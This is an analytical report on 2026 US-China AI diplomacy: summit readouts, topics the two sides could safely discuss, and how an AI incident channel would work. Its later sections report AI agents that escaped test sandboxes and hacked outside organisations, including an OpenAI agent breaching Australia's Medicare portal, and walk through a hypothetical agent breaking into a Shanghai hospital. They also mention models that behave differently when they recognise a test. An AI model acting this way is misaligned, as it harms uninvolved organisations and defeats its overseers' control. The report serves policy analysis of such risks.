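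The talks took place in New York, during the economic and trade consultations of 20 and 21 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, which met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has several lines on trade but only one sentence on AI, which reports that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues". This confirms that they discussed AI, but does not show which risks they covered, for how long, or whether any technical experts were present.

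All three officials named work mainly on economic policy. The two delegations were better matched than in Geneva because the people in charge had similar jobs and already knew each other from the trade talks. But it is unclear who, if anyone, represented the agencies that test AI models or deal with cyberattacks.

The New York talks were the first US-China dialogue on AI since Trump returned to office, but not the first ever. The Chinese commerce ministry and Fortune's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) both called them the first dialogue on AI. The ministry was probably counting only talks in a new forum.

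### Washington, September 2026: two readouts compared

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. In public the two leaders sounded far apart on AI. At the White House on 24 September Xi urged that AI stay "under human control", while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi proposed that the countries continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

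The two governments were much closer in their written statements. The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its list of results on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the AI passages from both.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "SI" | "AI" |
| Status of the forum | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agree on its "establishment" |
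| Purpose | to "exchange views on risks and benefits" | to "exchange views on risks and benefits" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' documents are worded so similarly that officials must have worked from a shared draft or compared texts before publishing. Readers can therefore safely treat the forum, its purpose and the plan for an incident channel as jointly stated, though neither government signed the other's document.

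The two governments differ most visibly in what they call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Only the American side has claimed this, and the Chinese government kept "AI" in both its list of results and its readout from Shenzhen two months later, which counts against the claim. The difference does little harm for now, but it could matter more in a treaty. Specialists normally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses humans, which does not yet exist, so a treaty on "SI" would need to make clear that it also covers the models people use today.

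The two texts also differ on whether the forum already existed. The White House wrote as if it did, while the Chinese government recorded a decision to create it. Both call the November meeting the "next exchange", which implies that New York was the first. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new forum would hold its first meeting, and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning did not say that the first meeting had already happened, and referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, a brief notice on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

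The two texts match exactly on the forum's purpose. Neither passage mentions non-state actors, which Bessent had presented as the reason for the talks in May. Neither mentions misuse or human control, which Xi had raised the day before the visit ended. Because the forum also covers AI's benefits, either side can use it to discuss trade in AI or medical uses of AI, and spend less time on dangers.

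The difference between "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one affects how to judge whether the governments kept to their plan. A meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text, while one in the last week of November would have satisfied the Chinese text but arguably been late under the American one.

Neither government announced that the incident channel was working. The two passages do not define an incident, set a date or name the offices that would answer a call.

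Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) also lists an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Xinhua's summary does not connect this to AI, but it could become relevant. If an autonomous drone or ship behaved strangely near the other country's forces, officers would probably want to use a military line, and a second channel for AI incidents could leave them unsure which one to call.

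The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the Chinese statement "light on details" and found no major breakthroughs in the summit's results. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more positive. He thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was meant to make the relationship more stable and less dependent on the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

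### Two versions of the November agenda

The Chinese government continued to support the dialogue publicly after the summit. On 28 September, Guo Jiakun said China was ready to keep exchanging views with the United States through the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He also repeated the Chinese side's argument in Geneva that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI.

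Neither government is known to have published an agenda for November, but what each side wanted became somewhat clearer. The fullest Chinese source is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the state-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天). It cites an unnamed person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side, who said that time had been very short in September, so the governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary suggests that the two sides could agree on a shared way to classify AI risks, starting with what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They could also settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The commentary also calls for China to take a full part in discussions of AI and for more countries to have a say. It is unclear how much of this came from the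 person cited and how much from Yuyuan Tantian's own writers.

Bessent gave the American account on 10 November, telling the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, The Straits Times reported.

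Both versions include alerts about serious incidents. Only Bessent's includes testing before release, and only the Chinese commentary includes a shared classification of risks. These two subjects are compatible, since testers need to know which risks to look for. But each side would start with a different one, and an official who came to compare test methods might find the other delegation still debating what "major risk" means. The Geneva talks went wrong in a similar way.

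Relations over AI also grew tenser in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. The United States had just signed an agreement with nine other countries on supply chains for AI. On 16 November a reporter asked Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the meeting. She objected to drawing ideological lines in AI and to forming closed, exclusive groups, but confirmed that the two sides were still in contact about the meeting (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). On the same day the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

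### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. It was their third meeting of the year, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Public accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke pointed out in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). This was a change from September, when he had publicly resisted guardrails. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. A guardrail in his sense could be anything from a shared principle to a test that both countries require, as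 long as no international body enforces it.

The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it "always remains under human control", a position he had already taken in Washington. The readout records that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for their relationship, but it attributes the statement on AI to Xi alone and reports no reply from Trump on the subject. The statement on AI is therefore good evidence of what the Chinese government wants, but weak evidence of an agreement.

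Bessent gave the most specific account, telling CNBC on 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He presented this as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip and added that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. The Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Voice of America noted in November that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

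Bessent was in a good position to know what the presidents discussed, because he was on the trip and leads the American side of the dialogue, but he also had an interest in showing results. The Chinese government is not known to have confirmed his account. That doesn't mean he was wrong, since readouts often leave things out.

The content of the understanding is also uncertain, because Bessent described it in more than one way. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and then of "major military actions" that AI should not take autonomously. The difference could matter a great deal for a ship's air-defence system, which may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Some such systems can fire without waiting for an order. A person would need to be involved each time they fired if the understanding covered any military decision, but not if it covered only the launch of a major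 operation. It is also unclear whether being "involved" would mean approving each target or only switching the weapon on beforehand. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

### The declaration with Putin

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin of Russia, and the three issued a joint declaration. Unlike the separate readouts on AI, the declaration is a single text agreed by all the leaders involved, but it contains nothing about AI. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), its four points concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons.

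In the nuclear point, the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention who, or what, should decide to launch a weapon, although this would have been the natural place to repeat the principle of human control. AI Safety China reported that Sun Chenghao had proposed in May that the 2024 statement be extended to other nuclear powers, including Russia. The Shenzhen declaration did not take up this idea.

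The declaration's promises are modest. The leaders gave no timetable for the nuclear dialogue, and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Did the SI Dialogue meet in November?

There is no known public record of a separate SI Dialogue session in November 2026. Neither government is known to have announced a date for one, published a readout or explained a delay.

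This silence is a little surprising, because China publicised the first meeting of another new forum. On 19 November its commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, through which the two countries are negotiating tariff cuts, had met by video six days earlier, as Ng reported. China might have announced an AI session held at about the same time. But officials could have met without announcing it, since AI is a more sensitive subject than farm goods.

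It is also possible that the governments count the leaders' own conversation in November as the exchange they had promised, in which case they kept to the schedule. The conversation covered AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But it lasted an hour and also covered trade and Taiwan, which would have left little time to discuss methods of testing models or the definition of an incident. The work both sides had scheduled for November needed specialists, and there is no public evidence that specialists met.

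### What is not public

Bessent leads the SI Dialogue for the United States, and He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York, but neither government is known to have published a list of its member agencies. It is unclear whether the military, the institutes that test models or the AI companies have any part in it. The membership will affect what the forum can do, because Treasury officials would depend on others to judge, for example, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

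No official agenda or minutes are public either, and the governments have not published shared definitions of their terms. Official statements use "SI", "risk", "incident" and "human control" without explaining them. Some vagueness helped the two sides agree in September, because neither had to give anything up. Staying vague will be harder once officials have to decide whether a particular event is serious enough to report.

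The next opportunity is the G20 summit of large economies in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Trade may well take up most of their time, because the tariff cuts still need final approval and the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. In the report carried by AsiaOne, Reuters listed both issues as business for Miami but did not mention AI among the expected decisions. The action plan that the two sides agreed to draw up in Shenzhen could include AI, but its contents are not public.

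## Which AI risks can the two sides discuss without helping each other's AI programmes?

The United States and China can safely discuss most of the AI risks they share if they talk about how to test for a danger and leave out details that would help someone cause it. It is often hard to know how much to share, because knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more capable, and explaining how a defence works can show an attacker how to get past it.

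Training on human feedback is the standard example of a safety technique that also makes models more capable. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions, and so more useful to a company or an army. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that sharing such a technique with a rival reduces the risk of accidents but also helps the rival build better systems, including offensive ones. Research into how models work internally, which many people do for safety, also seems to have helped developers build models that can handle longer texts.

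Delegates can also reveal what their side knows about AI capabilities without describing any technique. If one side keeps raising biological weapons designed with AI, the other may conclude that the first has seen a model that can design them. Guest and Williams call this "unintended capabilities disclosure". Some American politicians worry more about theft. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May 2026 that talks with China would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

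### Three tests for a topic

A topic suits these talks if it passes three tests:

- **Shared harm:** both countries face the danger, so neither gains by leaving the other exposed to it.
- **Little transfer of capability:** the exchange does not help either side build a stronger model or weapon.
- **No secrets:** the two sides can share useful results without revealing sensitive facts about their models, armed forces or infrastructure.

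In the early 1960s, during the Cold War, the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. The devices add nothing to a weapon's power, and few AI safeguards are so easy to separate from the technology they protect. For example, training a model to refuse a request changes the same parameters that hold its knowledge.

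How much capability an exchange transfers also depends on what the other side already knows. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by about 3% on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from about 15% early in the year. If that is right, American experts know fewer general techniques that their Chinese counterparts don't, though the gap in one dangerous skill can still be large when the gap in scores is small.

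Some researchers would have the two sides break the rule on secrets. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the two governments tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. Without this information, neither government could judge how close its rival was to a catastrophically dangerous system, or when both should hold back. This is a good argument for governments that already want to restrain AI together, but experts at a first meeting would have no authority to release such facts and could not check what they heard in return.

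### What researchers have found

Bucknall and his 21 co-authors made the most systematic attempt to sort safety research by how risky it is to share. They assessed four kinds of work for four dangers: that joint work might advance AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do damage, for example by hiding a "backdoor" in shared software.

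They judged two kinds of work to be less challenging. One is research on verification, such as ways to confirm how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Verification mostly checks existing claims, so it adds little capability, although an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security. The other is writing protocols, meaning agreed procedures and standards. These mainly record what both sides already know, but governments sometimes use standard-setting to favour their own companies.

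Shared infrastructure and evaluations looked harder to cooperate on safely. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to build something harmful. Evaluations are difficult because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full ability, and developers can use the same methods to improve their models. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products.

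These are reasoned judgements by experts. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure what had leaked from real projects, and none of them lists a Chinese affiliation. Other scientists have already applied their conclusions slightly too broadly. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, published by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, compares safety research to the way Boeing and Airbus share safety information, and cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on verification, risk-management standards and "risk evaluations". Risk evaluations belong to one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues found harder. The Singapore text does say "certain" evaluations, and it matters a great deal which ones are chosen.

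For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for overlap between the two countries' concerns. They collected 430 quotations from 44 policy and company documents, which they read in the original languages, and found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. This is evidence that both countries could be harmed by the same problems, but it doesn't show that an exchange would be safe. Customers pay for reliability, for example, so a method that stops a model from making things up would be valuable to any competitor.

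Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports a more recent survey, done before the September 2026 summit. Thirteen experts rated 12 topics from 1 to 5, both for their value in reducing serious risks and for the chance that official talks would make progress. Seven of the experts were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on Track 2 talks or AI safety. Weapons risks, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk had the highest combined ratings.

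The former officials were much more pessimistic. They thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Their doubts deserve some weight because they have seen such talks fail. But the sample is tiny, and Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recruited the participants through professional contacts and referrals. No current officials from either country took part.

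The studies are also less independent than they look. Siddiqui is an author of both 2025 papers, Singer is a co-author of the Bucknall paper, and Kimmel took some of the survey's topics from Siddiqui's work.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

Criminals who use AI to hack banks or hospitals threaten both countries. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, says the two countries share a national security interest in stopping terrorists and criminal networks from launching such attacks.

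Cyberattacks are nevertheless hard to discuss in detail. Defenders and attackers use the same skills, and the two governments also spy on each other's networks. If American experts explained how they get a model to find flaws, they could help Chinese hackers. Bucknall and colleagues add that even estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure.

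The two sides could more easily cooperate on fixing flaws in open-source software that both countries use. When a model finds a flaw, its operator can tell the software's maintainers without sharing the model or explaining how it searched, and the maintainers can publish a fix for everyone. This still depends on governments reporting what they find. American agencies sometimes keep a flaw secret for their own use. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within two days, and American officials fear this lets Chinese hackers learn of the flaws early.

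The misuse of AI for biological and chemical weapons is a better subject. A dangerous pathogen could spread from either country to the other, and both have joined the treaties that ban these weapons. The main information to protect is technical knowledge that would be dangerous in anyone's hands, so both governments have the same reason to keep it out of the talks, but they can still compare how they test whether a model provides it.

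### AI that malfunctions

Loss of control would most clearly harm both countries if a runaway system could cross borders. "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which uses ASI to mean AI that surpasses humans. The same paper suggests that joint safety research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. The shared interest in preventing loss of control is less certain for today's systems, because a government might not mind a small failure that only embarrassed its rival.

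Guest and Williams think that tests of whether a model can evade human oversight are safer to share than tests of whether it can carry out attacks. Both kinds of test can show how to bring out the ability they measure, but a state could use a better cyberattack against its rival, while it would gain little from a model that escapes its operators' control.

Discussing tests of whether a model can copy itself to another computer and keep working without help could aid the other side's AI programme, because these tests also measure skills that make a good commercial agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. Guest and Williams raised this problem in 2024, and it matters more now that companies compete to sell agents. They suggest safer technical subjects, including ways to detect when a model is behaving abnormally and ways to prevent accidents when several AI systems interact.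 Simple trading programs contributed to such an accident in 2010, when American share prices briefly collapsed in the "flash crash".

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested two current problems to discuss at the Brookings event in October 2026. One is how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. The other is how to build a "sandbox", a closed environment for testing, that the model cannot escape. Kimmel mentions AI agents that have escaped their sandboxes to hack other companies. Experts can discuss the principles of a good sandbox, but a company that described its own in detail would help others find weaknesses in it.

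AI failures in critical infrastructure are an awkward topic for the two countries. MacCarthy and Schonander want them to discuss invented facts, defective code and mistaken recommendations that could do catastrophic harm to infrastructure. Both countries could make the same mistakes, but a power cut would mostly hurt people in the country where it happened. Sharing general ways to make AI more reliable would also make the other side's AI more capable, and details about a weak system could help an attacker choose a target. The two sides would do better to discuss accidents that are already public, and precautions such as keeping a manual way to run a power station when its software fails.

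### Nuclear command

Both countries could be destroyed if an AI system gave a false warning of a nuclear attack and a leader believed it. Discussing how to prevent this would do little to advance either country's AI, but secrecy would soon limit the conversation, because neither government will explain how its early-warning software works or how a warning would reach its leaders.

Officials could start from the 2024 statement on human control and ask what it requires in practice. For example, they could discuss whether a person should check a warning against a second source that does not use AI, and how much time someone needs to make a real decision. The two sides could work through an invented crisis without describing their own systems.

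Experts disagree about how much such talks can achieve. After the 2023 Woodside summit, Tsinghua researchers wrote in an essay published in English as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* that there was some consensus on basic principles for AI in defence, but they expected more from talks on subjects such as crime and terrorism. Kimmel's former officials put nuclear risk among the most feasible topics. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since they answered after the 2024 statement showed that the leaders could agree on a principle. Agreeing on procedures would be harder, particularly while China is expanding its nuclear forces.

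### A biological misuse test

All these topics involve evaluation methods, and a biological example shows which parts of a test the two sides could share. Suppose an American and a Chinese institute both want to know whether a model helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed for a biological weapon. Each could run an "uplift study", which measures how much the model adds to what people can do without it. One group of volunteers would use only the internet, and another would also use the model. Both groups would attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills, and experts would grade the results without knowing who had used the model.

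The institutes could learn a lot from each other about how to design these studies. Suppose 10% of the volunteers succeed without the model and 25% succeed with it. If each group has 100 people, the margin of error on that 15-point difference is about 10 points either way, so the model probably helped. If each group has only 20 people, the margin is about 23 points, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. Understanding this could help an institute avoid a false alarm or false reassurance without teaching it anything about pathogens.

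| Part of the study | The institutes could share | They should keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Group sizes, time limits, grading rules and harmless sample tasks | Dangerous questions and their answers |
| Model | Its name and version, and whether its safeguards were on | Its weights, unless they are already public |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | How long testers tried and how they organised the work | The prompts or extra training that succeeded |
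| Results | Whether the model helped, and roughly how much | What it told the volunteers, and which difficult steps it helped them complete |

They could also agree on one reporting format, so that each institute recorded the same facts. Otherwise, a reader might compare a model tested with safeguards on to one tested with safeguards off, and mistake the difference in safeguards for a difference in the models' knowledge.

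The results are the hardest part to share. Even a rough score for an unreleased model would show a rival how capable it was. The institutes could avoid this by starting with an open-weight model that both can download, so they would not need to exchange weights. If their results differed, they could look for the reason in their methods. They should still keep some findings private, because if they announced that a particular model helps with weapons, terrorists would know which one to download.

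Singer divides the information in much the same way. He would let the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, but not how they prompt models to reveal sensitive data or what specialist biological knowledge they feed into models. He also wants the American government to consult frontier developers before the talks, because they know which details would expose their intellectual property. He acknowledges that the companies have their own interests, and they might describe an embarrassing result as a trade secret.

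If the institutes keep their test questions secret, neither can tell whether a model passed the other's test because it was harmless or because the test was too easy. They could check part of each other's work by grading the same set of harmless answers. Bucknall and colleagues also mention early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the test data private. But the governments would have to trust the technology, and *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, from Brookings, raises the same problem about privacy techniques for sharing data in general.

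### What the experts want to discuss

Chinese and American experts published several proposed agendas around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing and in the two months after it. AI Safety China summarised the three Chinese proposals below.

| Expert | Proposed subjects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao Qian, Tsinghua | Safety evaluation, crisis exercises, shared terms and communication about incidents | Narrow topics on which interests overlap |
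| Sun Chenghao, Tsinghua | Nuclear command, loss of control over agents, terrorist misuse, deepfakes, jobs, climate and health | Red lines that both sides can accept |
| Cai Cuihong, Fudan | Evaluation methods, red teaming, cyberattacks, fraud, infrastructure, loss of control and nuclear command | Reciprocity, limited scope and a role for developing countries |
| Scott Singer, Carnegie | Tests for extreme risks and the organisation of red teams | No grand bargain, and no trade of chips for safety measures |
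| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons, infrastructure failures and ways to reduce these risks | An exchange of practices, with no negotiation |

Xiao, Cai and the Americans all include testing methods, so these are the most promising topic to start with. The agreement is encouraging because these experts disagree about much else. Sun's agenda is far broader than Singer's, and a single meeting that tried to cover nuclear weapons, employment and climate change would probably make little progress on any of them.

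Cai's condition of reciprocity could cause more trouble. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks for assessing risk that the United States had defined by itself. The Chinese side would therefore object if American officials asked it to adopt a finished set of tests. China has its own work to contribute. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed evaluations for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's.

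The two sides could avoid this problem by starting with a list of risks that neither government wrote. An article from Tsinghua CISS proposes the categories in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by scientists from many countries. These categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider risks to society. They could also provide the shared classification of risks that Yuyuan Tantian, the Chinese state-media account, wanted the November talks to produce.

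Other Americans want the agenda to go further. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. They also cite the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious for now. They would discuss how to make open-weight models more secure, but would not press China to give them up, because Chinese officials would see that pressure as an attempt to hold back their companies.

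### The same words with different meanings

The two sides could agree on an agenda and still misunderstand it, partly because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". They may also think about the same risk differently. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese documents place chemical hazards under "content security", while American documents focus on how much a model adds to someone's ability to make a weapon. An official concerned with content might be satisfied when a model refuses to print a recipe, while one concerned with added ability would also want to know whether the model helps a chemist work out why an experiment failed.

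"Misuse" is just as ambiguous. Guest and Williams point out that China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", so Chinese regulators may count political criticism as misuse. A filter that blocks questions about nerve gas could block questions about the Communist Party if given different instructions. American experts need to consider what else a filtering technique could block before they share it.

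Xi called for "secure and controllable" AI at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Kimmel explains that such language can mean protecting users, or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Chinese experts have similar doubts about American language. Cai warns that "AI security" should not become an excuse to treat civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange as threats. The Fudan commentary notes that Bessent spoke of putting "U.S. values" into AI practices and spreading them around the world, which is not a neutral way to describe a safety standard.

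Engineers would probably notice these differences sooner than diplomats, but they may not have the authority to decide what to share. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing from the Asia Society, warns that neither government has yet brought together the people who can evaluate models and those responsible for national security and diplomacy. Before negotiating any definitions, the two delegations could classify the same invented cases to find out how much they disagree. These might include a student who asks how a nerve agent works, a chemist who asks a model to improve a reaction, and an activist who asks how to get round a website block. If only one side calls the third case misuse, they will know that they do not yet agree on what a rule against "misuse" would prohibit.

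## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

A channel for AI incidents could help only if a company noticed an incident quickly and told its government, and if officials in both countries knew whom to contact and what to tell them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create such a channel but have made almost nothing public about how it would operate.

### From an alarm to a reply

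A warning would have to pass through six steps. A company or agency detects that an AI system has done something dangerous. An official decides that the event is serious enough to report, and the government sends a message in an agreed format. Someone on the other side with the authority to act then has to receive the message and reply. Finally, the two sides follow up by exchanging evidence and repairing the damage.

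| Step | Public position in early December 2026 | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | Whether companies must tell their government, and how soon |
| Threshold | Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents | What is serious, and who decides |
| Message | Bessent wants direct, prompt warnings | The deadline, the language and the contents |
| Receipt | None | Which office answers, and whether it has staff at night |
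| Reply | None | Whether a government has to reply at all |
| Follow-up | None | Whether the two sides share records or investigate together |

Most of what is known comes from Bessent. After the New York talks on 20 September, he told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two governments announced the channel within a week. But on 3 October, Brown (2026) wrote in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still "plans to propose" a notification process and thought Beijing would agree to it. The two governments therefore seem to have agreed on the idea of a channel in September and left the procedure for later.

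In November Bessent added that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public definition of such an incident, and neither government is known to have published one since.

The threshold may be the hardest part to agree on. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, says the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. The Chinese side does not want to leave that decision to the United States alone, according to the commentary. The two sides need a threshold because AI systems misbehave often. Huxiu cites a British research group that recorded 306 cases of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day. Most of them would not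 interest a foreign government, and an official who received ten alerts a day would soon stop reading them carefully.

Bessent's phrase about each country's "own" models also leaves a gap. If a criminal in Europe downloads an open-weight Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank, the Chinese developer cannot see what the copy is doing, so the Chinese government would have nothing to report. Reporting would also be awkward in a case Bessent described to Axios, in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The leak harmed China, which would hardly want to alert Washington that an American company was holding its secrets.

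Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that the two countries need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. He thinks these could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis, and that they require only an admission of shared weaknesses, not strategic trust. That seems right for the message itself, since two governments that distrust each other can still agree on a form for reporting which system an AI agent has entered, whether the agent is still running and who can answer questions.

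### A hypothetical breach of a Chinese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent and asks it to compare the cost of cancer treatment in several countries. The agent can't find the prices on the public website of a large hospital in Shanghai, so it uses a flaw in the appointment system to break into the hospital's network. It copies billing records, and the appointment system crashes. Nobody at the company or in the American government intended this.

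This scenario is plausible. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists several break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI models escaped their training environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations that month. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the limits of their safety tests, so the hospital could just as easily be American and the company Chinese.

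After one hour, the US government would probably know nothing. At best, the company's monitoring software would have stopped the agent and alerted an engineer, who could see that the agent had connected to a server in China but not yet what it had done there. The hospital would know that patients could not book appointments, and might blame an ordinary fault.

Within a day, a well-prepared company could reconstruct the agent's commands and call an American agency. Officials would then know which model was involved and what task it had been given. Before they could assure Beijing that the breach was an accident, they would need to check that no American intelligence agency was in the same network. That could take time, since few officials are allowed to know about such operations. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators might trace the intrusion to computers rented from an American cloud company.

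After one week, Washington could have the full record, an explanation from the company and a description of the flaw the hospital needs to repair. But if the company had missed the breach or told no one about it, American officials might still know only what Beijing had told them. By then the Chinese government could have publicly accused the United States or hacked something in return.

Beijing would have good reasons to suspect an attack. The intrusion came from the United States, and the stolen billing records could show which officials were ill and with what. In 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, so Chinese investigators would already have a suspect. An AI agent looking for prices may also search files and try passwords much as a spy would. A government whose spying operation had failed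 might also claim that its AI did it by accident.

The timing of a warning would strongly affect whether Chinese officials believed it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose they think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect Washington to report nine out of ten real accidents. If they have already traced the breach, they would also expect a guilty Washington to call it an accident, perhaps eight times out of ten, because it would have little to lose by denying an attack. The message would raise the probability of an accident only from 50% to 53%. But if the message arrived before the hospital had noticed an intrusion, a guilty government would be revealing its own operation. If Chinese officials expected a guilty government to do that in only one attack out of twenty, the same message would raise the probability to 95%.

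An incident at a single hospital would be unlikely to start a war, but the stakes would be higher if an agent entered a network connected to military command. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026), Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks with very serious consequences, possibly including cyberattacks.

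### How long the Medicare warning took

A real breach shows how slow notification can be, even between friendly countries. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

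| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
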